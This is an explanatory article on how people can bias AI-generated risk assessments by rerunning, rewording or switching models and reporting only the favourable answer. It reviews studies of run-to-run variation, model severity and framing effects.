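# Assessor and Prompt Shopping in AI-Generated Risk Assessments

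## What an AI-generated risk assessment is, and how selection can distort it

An AI-generated risk assessment is an AI model's estimate of how likely some harm is or how severe it would be. The model is usually a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and writes a reply to a written instruction called a prompt. The reply may be a probability, a rating such as "low" or "high", or a sum of money, and it normally comes with a few paragraphs of reasoning.

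A model may give different answers to the same question, and asking again takes little time or money. Someone who would profit from a low risk estimate can therefore ask many times, try several models or reword the question, and pass on only the answer that suits them. This is called assessor shopping when the requests go to different models, and prompt shopping when the wording changes. Both resemble the older practices of p-hacking, where a researcher tries many analyses and publishes the one that reaches statistical significance, and forum shopping, where a litigant picks the court most likely to rule in their favour.

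### One battery, twenty answers

Suppose a company has developed a battery for electric bicycles and wants liability insurance. The insurer asks for the probability that the battery will cause at least one fire with a death or serious injury in its first year on sale. The company gives a language model the design documents and test results, asks for the probability and gets 4.3%. It then sends the identical request nineteen more times. In order of size, the twenty answers in per cent are:

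1.1, 1.8, 2.2, 2.5, 2.7, 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6, 3.9, 4.1, 4.3, 4.6, 5.0, 5.3, 5.8, 6.4, 7.1, 8.5, 11.5

The company files one page with the insurer. It gives the AI assessment as 1.1% and attaches the reasoning that came with that answer.

The company is the *requester*, which commissions the assessment and gains from a particular result. The insurer is the *reader*, which relies on the reported figure; in other cases the reader is a regulator, a board, a court or the public. The *assessor* is the AI model, including its version and settings, and the *evidence file* is the set of documents, data and test results that the requester gives it. A *configuration* is the full combination of assessor, prompt, settings, tools (such as web search) and evidence file. A *run* is one execution of a configuration, producing one assessment. The company ran a single configuration twenty times, and the *spread*,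 or range of results, was 1.1% to 11.5%. *Shopping* means trying several configurations or runs and reporting one because its result is favourable.

Nothing on the filed page is false. The assessor did produce 1.1%, it worked from the real documents, and the attached reasoning belongs to that number. An auditor who checked the log of that run would find nothing wrong. But 1.1% is the lowest of the twenty answers the assessor gave for this battery, which have a median of 4.0% and a mean of 4.5%. The insurer sees only the 1.1% and assumes it is typical.

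How much this matters depends on how the insurer uses the number. Suppose the insurer refuses cover above 2%. Two of the twenty answers fall below that line, so a company that made one run and filed the result would pass about one time in ten, and a pass would give the insurer some information about the battery. With the same odds on each run, a company that makes twenty runs will get at least one passing answer about 88% of the time, and the insurer can't tell from the filed page how many runs the company made.

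Nobody knows the true risk, and the median of 4% could be wrong, perhaps badly. If this assessor tends to overstate the danger of fire, the lowest answer, 1.1%, may even be the closest to the truth. But the company did not choose it for that reason and had no way of knowing. Selection adds a bias toward the answer the requester wants, on top of any error the assessor already has, and readers cannot correct for that bias if nobody has disclosed it.

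### When revising the prompt is legitimate

Many people run an assessor many times without shopping, because first prompts are often poor and need revision. Whether a requester was shopping depends on what they considered when deciding to stop.

The battery company looked at the answers for its own battery and deliberately took the lowest. An engineer at the same company might also end up selecting a low answer, with no wish to deceive anyone. Her first prompt returns 9%. This seems high to her, so she rereads the prompt and sees that she forgot to mention the circuit that cuts the current when a cell overheats. She adds it and gets 5%. That still seems high, and she finds that the reasoning is based on a cheaper charger than the one in the box. She corrects that and gets 1.4%, which looks right to her, so she files it.

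Each of her corrections improved the assessment, but she looked for mistakes only while the number was higher than she expected. Any omission that made the number too low, such as ignoring customers who buy third-party chargers, therefore went uncorrected. She does not quite fit the definition of shopping, since she kept the last answer because she believed it. But the insurer still receives a figure that is biased downward, as it would be if she had shopped deliberately. This habit is probably harder to police than deliberate shopping, because people who do it do not think they are doing anything wrong.

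Legitimate prompt development relies on cases whose outcomes are already known. The engineer could try prompts on older batteries with recorded fire histories, keep the prompt whose answers come closest to the record, and only then run it, unchanged, on the new battery. She could try fifty prompts this way without biasing the result, because her choice never depended on the answer for the battery she wants to insure. The method needs a record that the model has not memorised in training. Serious harms are rare, so there are few recorded cases for many of the risks that people most want to assess.

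### Assessments of this kind in use

Demand for risk estimates is growing faster than agreement on how to make them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, argues that the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and AI companies' safety commitments at the Seoul summit all call for developers to assess systemic risks but largely leave the methods undefined. The code of practice under the AI Act calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. A developer under such rules therefore has considerable freedom in how it produces its estimate.

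Some researchers already use language models to produce the numbers in risk assessments. The most complete worked example comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks and uses simulated experts to estimate most of the values. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), sets out the general method.

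The work begins with a scenario, for example a ransomware gang that breaks into small firms through a flaw in a public-facing application. The researchers write the yearly risk as a product of four factors:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The probability of success is itself a product, because the attacker has to get through every stage of the attack. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. The researchers multiply the terms P(*s*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ₋₁, *B*), where *s*ᵢ is success at stage *i* and *B* is the ability of the attacker's AI. Each term is the chance of getting through one stage given success at the stage before.

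They then use threat reports, past cases and expert review to set a baseline for each factor, which is the value it would have if AI gave attackers no real help. Next, an expert has to judge how far each factor would move if the attackers had an AI of a given ability. The researchers measure ability by the hardest task the AI can solve on one of two tests: Cybench, which has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, or BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ask the expert, roughly, what value the factor would have if an AI could do every task up to a given task in difficulty.

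Nine human experts answered that question for the small-firm ransomware scenario. They used a modified Delphi procedure, in which panellists make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. Each expert made fifty estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five benchmark tasks, and gave a range and a written rationale for each. The process took weeks or months of part-time work. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests panels of language models as a substitute for human panels, estimates that a typical three-round human study takes three to four months. All nine scenarios together required thousands of estimates, so the researchers used a simulated panel for the other eight.

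The panel was one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, given five expert profiles. One profile describes a "red team operator", a specialist who attacks a client's systems to test them. For each estimate, the model received the profile, the baseline value and the benchmark task. It was prompted to break the task into steps and judge their difficulty, make a first estimate, examine its confidence range and what that range would imply, and then give a final figure. The methodology paper specifies one estimate per profile at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that lets answers vary between runs. A cybersecurity expert checked all the resulting values for plausibility. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew a full set of factor values from one simulated expert at a time and multiplied them, which gave a distribution of yearly losses.

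For comparison, the researchers also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware scenario that the humans had assessed. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%. The factors are multiplied together, so two factors at 30% of their human values are enough to bring the total down to 9% of the human panel's. In places, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated panel's. Murray and colleagues therefore warn that their totals may be systematically too low, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

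The close agreement on probabilities is encouraging, but it comes from one scenario with nine human experts and no known true value. The simulated experts also differed less among themselves than the humans did, which may reflect real agreement or may mean that five profiles of one model are too similar. The model sometimes estimated that attackers would benefit less from an AI that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only an easier task, even though the prompt stated that the stronger AI could do everything the weaker one could.

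In the companion paper, Murray and colleagues also tested the model on known outcomes. They had it predict, from task descriptions alone, how long the fastest human team took to solve each Cybench puzzle, and its predictions reflected differences in difficulty. That is a fair test of whether the model understands the puzzles, but much weaker evidence that it can estimate the number of ransomware gangs. For quantities of that sort, no record links benchmark scores to real attacks, so the researchers used other checks, including whether the model's estimates followed the same trends as those of human experts. The estimates closely matched one of two expert groups. A requester with a stake in the answer could adjust the prompt until the estimates agreed with whichever group suited them.

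Nothing suggests that SaferAI did anything of the kind. It was not assessing its own product, and it published its design choices in detail. The work is relevant to shopping because a user with a stake in the result could misuse the same method. No company would commission twenty human panels in order to file the lowest result, but twenty simulated panels require only computing time. A company that did this with simulated panels would be choosing the lowest of a set of estimates that, in the only comparison available, were already lower than the human ones.

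Sometimes the interested party runs the assessor itself. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude carries out. The index measures automation, not the probability of harm, but it bears on risk because, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains, the company wants to track how close AI systems are to building their own successors. The scale, devised by the research group Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February, and AL5 for none of it.

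IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff and AI systems carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the automation levels. So Anthropic chose the records, the grouping, the rating model and its instructions, and it was rating its own product.

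The published accounts give no sign that Anthropic tried several raters and kept the most convenient result. It is also unclear which result would have been convenient. A high figure would promote Claude and support the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a coordinated slowdown, while a low one would calm worries about losing control of AI development. Business Today also reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of standard methods and the risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Still, readers of the index cannot check how many attempts Anthropic made.

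The value of outside review is limited by how open the company is. In November 2026, the nonprofit METR used internal data and staff interviews to conclude that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceding that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

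A requester who does want a particular answer can vary the run, the assessor, the wording of the request, or the evidence. In the battery case, the company changed only the run, by sending the same request again. It could also have switched to another model or another version of the same one, reworded the request, or selected which test results went into the file.

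## Why repeated runs and different models disagree about the same case

The battery company got twenty different answers from the same request and evidence file. Random variation within a single model can produce a spread like that. Sending the file to several models adds another source of variation, because some models give harsher ratings than others on the same facts.

### Chance inside one model

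A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token that could come next, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature. Suppose the answer so far reads "the fire risk is" and only two tokens are possible next, "low" with a score of 2 and "moderate" with a score of 1. The software picks "low" 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and 88% of the time at *T* = 0.5. At *T* = 0 it always picks the token with the highest score.

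A single sampled token can change the whole assessment, because every later token depends on the text before it. A run that has produced "moderate" will usually go on to give reasons for a moderate risk and a matching number. Two runs on the same case can therefore diverge at one word and end with different estimates, each with reasoning that supports it.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models repeated their own verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

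People who run evaluations do not always know which temperature they are using. In September 2025, Japan's AI Safety Institute released free safety evaluation software, which it describes as a way to put its published guidelines into practice (Japan AISI, 2026). The software uses a language model to give pass or fail verdicts. Tamba (2026) found in *Necessary but Not Sufficient* that the code never sets this grader's temperature, so the model provider applies its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on individual borderline items reached about 50%. These are verdicts on safety tests, not estimates of risk, but a pass may decide whether a system goes into use. If an item passes half the time, a developer who runs the test four times has a 94% chance of seeing at least one pass.

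Setting the temperature to 0 makes the answers more repeatable, but not fully. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers, and the verdict still changed on one or two of seven borderline items when the settings forced the grader to pick the most likely token every time.

The likely cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the mix at a given moment can change the order of the additions. A difference that small matters only when two tokens have almost equal scores. But a long answer has many steps where this can happen, and one swapped token may be enough to change the rest of the answer.

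Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists several hypotheses for the variation: rounding, differences between machines and, in some models, internal routing that depends on other customers' requests. Ayyagari did not test which is responsible. According to Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Kayla Schroeder and Zach Wood-Doughty had earlier found no variation at temperature 0 when they ran open models locally, which fits the idea that shared servers are the problem.

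Temperature 0 may also be unavailable. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer offer the setting.

### Reruns mostly change borderline verdicts

The most detailed measurements come from studies of "LLM judges", language models that compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. They judge the quality of writing, code or mathematics, not risk. The measurements are still useful here because researchers have repeated identical requests many times and recorded which verdicts changed.

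In a pilot published in September 2026, Ayyagari took 50 questions from Arena-Hard, a standard set of difficult user requests, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two other models' answers. The judge ran ten times on each question at temperature 0, with the model version fixed. The flip rate, the share of pairs of runs that disagreed, averaged 6.4% across the questions. The judge was unanimous on 80% of the questions, and the same model won overall in all ten runs.

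The flip rate, the chance that two randomly chosen runs disagree, measures reliability but understates what a shopper could use. A requester who runs the same question ten times needs only one run to give the answer they want. In the pilot, one question in five had at least one run that differed from the majority.

Ayyagari's full sweep produced similar results at a much larger scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared ten models with a fixed baseline, making 5,000 comparisons on Arena-Hard and 8,050 on AlpacaEval 2. It ran each comparison ten times. The flip rates were 4.9% and 5.3%, respectively. The shares of comparisons that changed at least once were higher, at 12.5% and 13.5%. In most of those that changed, the rarer verdict appeared in at least two of the ten runs. Half of the unstable Arena-Hard comparisons split seven to three or closer, so a requester would seldom need many attempts to get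 the rarer verdict.

The totals barely changed across the ten runs. The same models made up the top one, top three and top five every time, and no model went from beating the baseline overall to losing to it. Other judges were less consistent, by varying amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed up to 9.7%, depending on the benchmark, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of all pairs of runs. A requester who reruns an assessment to get a more favorable result would therefore have a better chance with Sonnet.

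Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found the same unevenness at temperature 1.0. Two OpenAI models compared answers on 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that task. Each model was unanimous on roughly three tasks in ten, but on eight of the 29 tasks more than 20% of its verdicts were in the minority. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the variation comes from order as well as chance.

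Yorke's study, from October 2026, found far more variation between runs at temperature 0. GPT-4.1 compared the answers of two fairly evenly matched models to 500 Arena-Hard questions. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts into a win, a tie or a loss. Across three identical runs on one day, 21.2% of these outcomes changed between runs. Only about 2% switched from a win for one model to a win for the other, and most of the changes were into or out of a tie.

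Yorke's rate is about four times Ayyagari's, for several possible reasons. Evenly matched models produce more close calls, and each of Yorke's outcomes combines two verdicts, either of which can change. The form of the answer may matter most. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning, only 2% to 7% of outcomes changed on a rerun, perhaps because a one-word answer leaves fewer points where two runs can differ.

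The judge's answers changed most often where it had little preference. On a rerun, they changed 43% of the time for questions that a separate run had scored as exact ties, against about 5% for those with the clearest winners. Similarly, small differences between risk ratings matter most near the reader's cutoff. If an assessor's answers for a battery range from 1.5% to 2.5%, an insurer with a 2% limit would accept or refuse the battery depending on which answer it saw. If the answers range from 8% to 12%, rerunning could still lower the reported figure but probably wouldn't get the company cover.

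### Why totals are harder to shop

Yorke converted the verdicts into an overall score from 0 to 100, and the three runs gave 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. These scores differ by at most 1.2 points, although a fifth of the outcomes changed. Between the first two runs, 56 questions moved toward one model and 49 toward the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

This is what averaging normally does to independent errors. The random part of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so an average over 500 items has about one twenty-second of the variation of a single item. The protection has limits:

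- A requester who can pick a different run for each item avoids the cancelling altogether. The average is only protected if every item has to come from the same run.
- A small movement can still matter when competitors are close together. Yorke's three runs placed the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.
- Many risk assessments have nothing to average. The battery company asked for one probability, and that probability is the whole result.

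Multiplication does not reduce variation in this way. SaferAI's yearly damage estimate, described earlier, is a product of four factors. If each factor varied independently by about 20% between runs, the product would vary by roughly 40%.

### Models differ in severity

Changing the model can shift every item's rating in the same direction, and averaging does not remove that shift. Researchers who study human examiners call this kind of difference severity, meaning that one examiner marks everything lower than another, even if both rank the candidates in much the same order.

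In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how severely twelve models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model graded every essay three times on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average. All twelve nonetheless had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations alone would not have revealed the gap. Sunkavalli also found that averaging repeated runs makes a model's grade more stable but not more accurate, since a lenient model remains lenient however many times it runs.

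Ayyagari's sweep shows a similar gap on MT-Bench, where judges score answers out of 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one set of answers an average of 9.58, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same set an average of 7.64.

These results fit a simple description of a score:

score = what the case deserves + the model's severity + the model's particular reaction to this case + chance

Rerunning the same model changes only the chance term, while switching models also changes the severity and the particular reaction to the case. Over many cases, the particular reactions tend to cancel out, as chance does, but the difference in severity remains.

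Yorke's comparison of judges shows both patterns. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved the overall score by 4.0 points, more than three times the largest difference between identical runs. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38% of individual outcomes, but the changes favoured neither side overall, so the score moved by only 0.2 points, less than in an ordinary rerun. Yorke ran each substitute only once, in May, with different software settings, so the figures reflect more than the change of model. Sunkavalli's gap is better supported because it is based on three runs per essay.

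Ayyagari also tested fifteen expected rankings, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held in all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held when the three Claude judges also had to agree. In one of the disputed cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Qwen3-235B, and every Claude judge reversed the order. Gemini may have favored its own answers, or the judges may have treated cut-off answers differently. A requester could take advantage of the difference between judges without knowing its cause.

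Shopping is also harder to detect when some assessors are consistently more lenient than others. A company that has learned from past cases which assessor tends to be lenient could run that assessor once on a new case and report the result, with no discarded runs to disclose.

### Five models rating the same company

*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) is the only study in this section in which models rated risk. The researchers wrote a description of a fictional technology firm that wants to become a business partner. The description covers 18 security controls, such as backups and staff training, and presents most of them favourably. Five models and 50 human professionals rated the risk from each control between 0 and 10. Each model did this five times, in separate conversations.

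| Rater | Average of 18 controls | Software inventory | Vulnerability management |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Human professionals | 3.60 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The firm could halve its average rating by switching from ChatGPT to DeepSeek, but the most lenient model depends on the question. Gemini has the second-lowest average, but it gave the highest rating of all for the software inventory, which covered only about 85% of the firm's software.

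The firm is fictional, so there is no true risk to check Pinto and colleagues' conclusion against when they say the models underestimate risk. The human ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points.

Pinto and colleagues report that the models were consistent in every run, which seems to conflict with the studies of LLM judges, but the Pinto design could only have revealed large instability. Five runs will more often than not miss an answer that appears one time in ten. The description the models assessed is also mostly reassuring, and no control had a pass mark, so there were few borderline decisions that could change between runs. The analysis also averages the five runs, which hides the lowest rating, the one a requester would report.

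The averages also suggest that the "consistent" ratings varied between runs. Five identical ratings in whole or half points would average to a whole or half point, but of the 90 averages, one for each model and control, 71 fall between those values. Llama's rating for backups, for example, averages 2.2. Unless the models answered in finer decimals, their ratings changed between runs in at least those 71 cases.

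The changes may have been small, and a small change would barely affect the overall result. A one-point drop on a single control lowers the 18-control average by less than 0.06, while switching from ChatGPT to DeepSeek lowers it by 1.42. But if the reader refuses any partner with a control rated above 2, one point on backups could determine whether the partner is accepted.

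## How wording and framing change AI forecasts and risk ratings

The battery company could also keep the same model and reword its request. Rerunning the same request changes the answer at random, so the company can't know in advance which run will help it. But a wording often has a similar effect each time, so the company can find a favourable wording on practice cases and then use it once for the real assessment, as it could with a lenient model.

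Some changes of wording ought to change the answer, and others ought not to:

| Change | Example from the battery case | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase | "How likely is it that..." instead of "What is the probability that..." | No |
| Logically equivalent reframing | Asking for the probability that the battery causes no such fire | No, the two probabilities should add up to 100% |
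| Assigned role or viewpoint | "Assess this as a fire investigator would" | Possibly |
| Altered question | Counting only fires that start with the supplied charger | Yes |

Altering the question is probably the easiest way to get a lower number. It's also the easiest to catch if the insurer sees the prompt. An estimate that counts only fires with the supplied charger may be quite accurate, and it misleads only if the company files it as the answer to the insurer's broader question. Reading the prompt doesn't help the insurer catch a paraphrase or an equivalent reframing, because the question is still the right one. Experiments are needed to measure how far such changes move the answer.

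### Neutral paraphrases

Two wordings can give different answers by chance alone, so a test of wording has to subtract the disagreement that reruns would produce anyway. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did this with 25 LLM judges and 880 items. The judges decided whether a statement was correct, rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, or picked the better of two passages or two responses. Each judge saw each item in two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and the researchers repeated the prompts unchanged to see how often the judge agreed with itself. Their measure is:

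effect of rewording = agreement across wordings − agreement on the identical prompt

If a judge gives answer *k* with probability *p*ₖ under one wording and *q*ₖ under the other, the expected effect of wording on agreement is −½ Σₖ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)². Suppose a judge rates a summary 4 in 90% of runs under the first wording and 60% under the second, and otherwise rates it 3. Two runs agree 58% of the time if they use different wordings and, on average, 67% of the time if they use the same one, so the effect is −9 percentage points. Even with an effect this small, a requester who wants a 3 can raise the chance of getting one from 10% to 40% by changing the wording.

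The expected value is negative whenever wording makes any difference, so only its size is informative. Bellibatlu and colleagues treated anything under 2 points as too small to matter, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results.

| Task | Average agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| Coherence, rated 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Factual accuracy, yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Better of two responses | 4.5 points |
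| More relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Models from the same company tend to resemble each other. After accounting for this, the researchers were confident only that coherence and factual accuracy exceeded the 2-point threshold.

The coherence result is the most relevant to risk assessment because many risk ratings also use five levels. Much of the instability comes from the five-point scale. When the researchers merged the ratings into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the loss fell to 7.4 points. Most disagreements on the full scale were by a single point, which matters mainly when a rating is close to the reader's cutoff.

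Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence rating on 99.8% of items when the prompt stayed the same, but on only 79.2% when the wording changed. An insurer who reran the company's exact prompt on a model like this would almost always get the same answer and might conclude that the assessment was sound, without learning that another wording often produces a different rating.

Nobody independent checked that the study's paired instructions ask for the same judgement. The items are not risk assessments, and the benchmark includes no OpenAI models. Bellibatlu and colleagues also cite Yagubyan's fifty-run study of two judges from one provider, in which switching between equivalent prompts changed the majority verdict in about a quarter of cases.

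### Gains and losses

A report on the battery could state that 99% of cells passed a crush test or that 1% failed. The two statements carry the same information, but people and language models often respond to them differently.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built 240 scenarios about important decisions involving health, money, work or a legal matter. In one, a person considers putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to one. The models had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain", and also rate its risk from 1 to 5.

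Across seven models, the recommendation differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases, though it almost never changed from yes to no (0.6%). In 92% of the changes, the model answered either "uncertain" to the gain version and "no" to the loss version, or "yes" to the gain version and "uncertain" to the loss version. The gain version makes the action look better in both patterns, so a requester can tell which version will help without testing them.

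To separate this effect from chance, Zhang and colleagues ran three of the models three times each on 32 of the scenarios and compared each gain answer with the loss answer from the same-numbered run. Recommendations changed in 36.8% of comparisons with the fixed templates and 34.2% with more conversational wording, so the effect doesn't depend on stilted phrasing. In the conversational version, GPT-4o-mini changed 56.5% of its recommendations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 32.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 14.1%.

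When the researchers reran the same conversational version, 7.1% of the comparisons disagreed, so framing produced nearly five times as much disagreement as rerunning. The 7.1% is an average over the three models, so it doesn't show how much of Gemini's 14.1% was due to chance.

The loss version also raised risk ratings, by an average of 0.285 points across the seven models. Ratings are whole numbers, so this average could come from a one-point rise in 28 or 29 cases out of 100 and no change in the rest. The average rise was largest, at 0.54 points, when the good outcome had a 20% chance, and smallest, at 0.11 points, when it had an 80% chance.

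Stating both probabilities in the prompt almost removed the framing effect. Recommendations then changed in 6.7% of cases, about as often as when the same prompt was rerun, and the average shift in the risk rating fell to roughly zero. Telling the model to ignore the framing worked less well, and 22.8% of recommendations still changed.

These models didn't have to estimate a probability, because the prompt gave them one. The study therefore shows that framing affects how a model rates and acts on a known risk, but it doesn't show whether framing affects forecasts. A person who mentions the chance of failure may be hinting that they are worried, and an adviser might reasonably respond to that hint. The effect is still a problem for an insurer when the company seeking cover chose the wording.

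### An event and its negation

One way to test a model's forecasts is to ask separately for the probability that something will happen and the probability that it won't. Suppose a model puts the chance of a serious battery fire at 4% and the chance of no serious fire at 92%. These add up to 96%, so at least one answer is wrong. A company could file the 4% figure even though the second answer implies 8%.

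*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turns the gap into a score:

*v* = |F(*P*) + F(not *P*) − 1| / √(F(*P*)(1 − F(*P*)) + F(not *P*)(1 − F(not *P*)) + β)

F is the forecast and β is a constant. The denominator is based on an imagined forecaster who simulates the world many times and reports how often the event occurs. This forecaster makes larger chance errors near 50% than near 0% or 100%, so the score penalizes the same gap less near 50%. Ignoring β, answers of 4% and 92% score 0.12, while answers of 52% and 44% score 0.06, although both pairs add up to 96% instead of 100%. The heavier penalty near 0% suits risk assessment, where most probabilities are small.

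Evidence on more recent models is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) checked whether the probabilities that models gave to competing outcomes of one event, such as each team winning a basketball championship, added up to 1. Most models did very well, which is encouraging because an event and its negation are the simplest case of competing outcomes. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) calls incoherence "the rule rather than the exception" when a model gets related questions one at a time. Its example is a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which can't both be right.

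Both accounts could be right. A model given all the outcomes together can make its probabilities add up to 100%, but it can't do this in separate conversations, where it has no other answers to compare. A requester who is shopping would ask about each outcome separately. It is still unknown how far from 100% the totals from current forecasting models would then be.

Elkins and Chun (2026) directly tested how negation affects moral judgements in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*. They gave 16 models statements that someone "should" or "should not" take an action, and counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. Four small open models supported the action 24% of the time when the statement said "should" and 77% when it said "should not". Commercial models were mostly steadier, but agreement among the models still fell from 73% to 59%. Setting the temperature to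 0 did not help.

The two statements are not exact opposites, since someone who thinks an action is optional can reject both, but human coders found that position in only one of 198 model answers. The yes-or-no measure is a bigger problem. It counted hedged answers and refusals as one side or the other, which overstated real support by 38%, so the true swing is probably smaller than the measured swing from 24% to 77%.

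The harm from such instability depends on who chooses the wording. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) turned each yes-or-no problem in law, medicine and finance into at least 54 differently phrased questions, some negated and some with a slanted premise. A model got credit for a problem only if it answered every version correctly. The nine open models tested could score well on average but close to zero on this stricter test. If errors are independent, a model that is right 98% of the time gets all 54 versions right only about a third of the time. Average accuracy matters to an ordinary user, who asks once. But a shopper needs only one version that gives the wrong answer they want, so the strict score is a better guide to how vulnerable a model is to shopping.

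### Prompts that tell the model how to forecast

Prompts often include advice on method, such as "start from how often similar events have happened". This advice doesn't change the question but may well improve the answer, so if it changes the forecast, that isn't necessarily a fault.

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 100 questions about events in late 2024. A second study added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and longer prompts. In the main analyses, no prompt clearly improved accuracy, and three made it worse.

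The study measured how accurate the forecasts were, not how much they varied between prompts, so that result doesn't show that prompts hardly matter. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If one of two events happens and the other doesn't, a prompt that produces forecasts of 30% for both has a Brier score of 0.29, and so does a prompt that produces 70% for both. The two prompts are equally accurate, but their forecasts differ by 40 percentage points on each question.

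The averages in the second study suggest that prompts did change the forecasts. One prompt, which had the model start from past frequencies and then imagine 100 similar cases, gave a mean forecast of 38.4%. Another, which had the model work through odds under different conditions, gave a mean of 50%. The study has no baseline from rerunning the same prompt and reports no spread for individual questions, so it can't show how much a requester could gain on one case. But the prompt with the low average was about as accurate as the plain control prompt, so a company that wanted a low number could choose that prompt and defend it as good forecasting practice.

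### Roles and viewpoints

Asking a model to answer as a particular expert, or from the viewpoint of a particular group, may change its answer for good reasons. For example, a surgeon and a patient face different risks from the same diagnostic tool. SaferAI gave its simulated experts different profiles because it wanted a range of opinions.

Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, examined how much the viewpoint matters. They had a language model identify risks in three AI systems, using a standard list of AI risks from IBM. Each request named a group that used the system or was affected by it, such as surgeons, patients or transport regulators. They recorded a conflict whenever the model identified a risk for one group but not another.

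| System | Groups | Risks | Risks in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 66% |
| Autonomous vehicle | 9 | 25 | 56% |
| Medical diagnosis | 9 | 47 | 21% |

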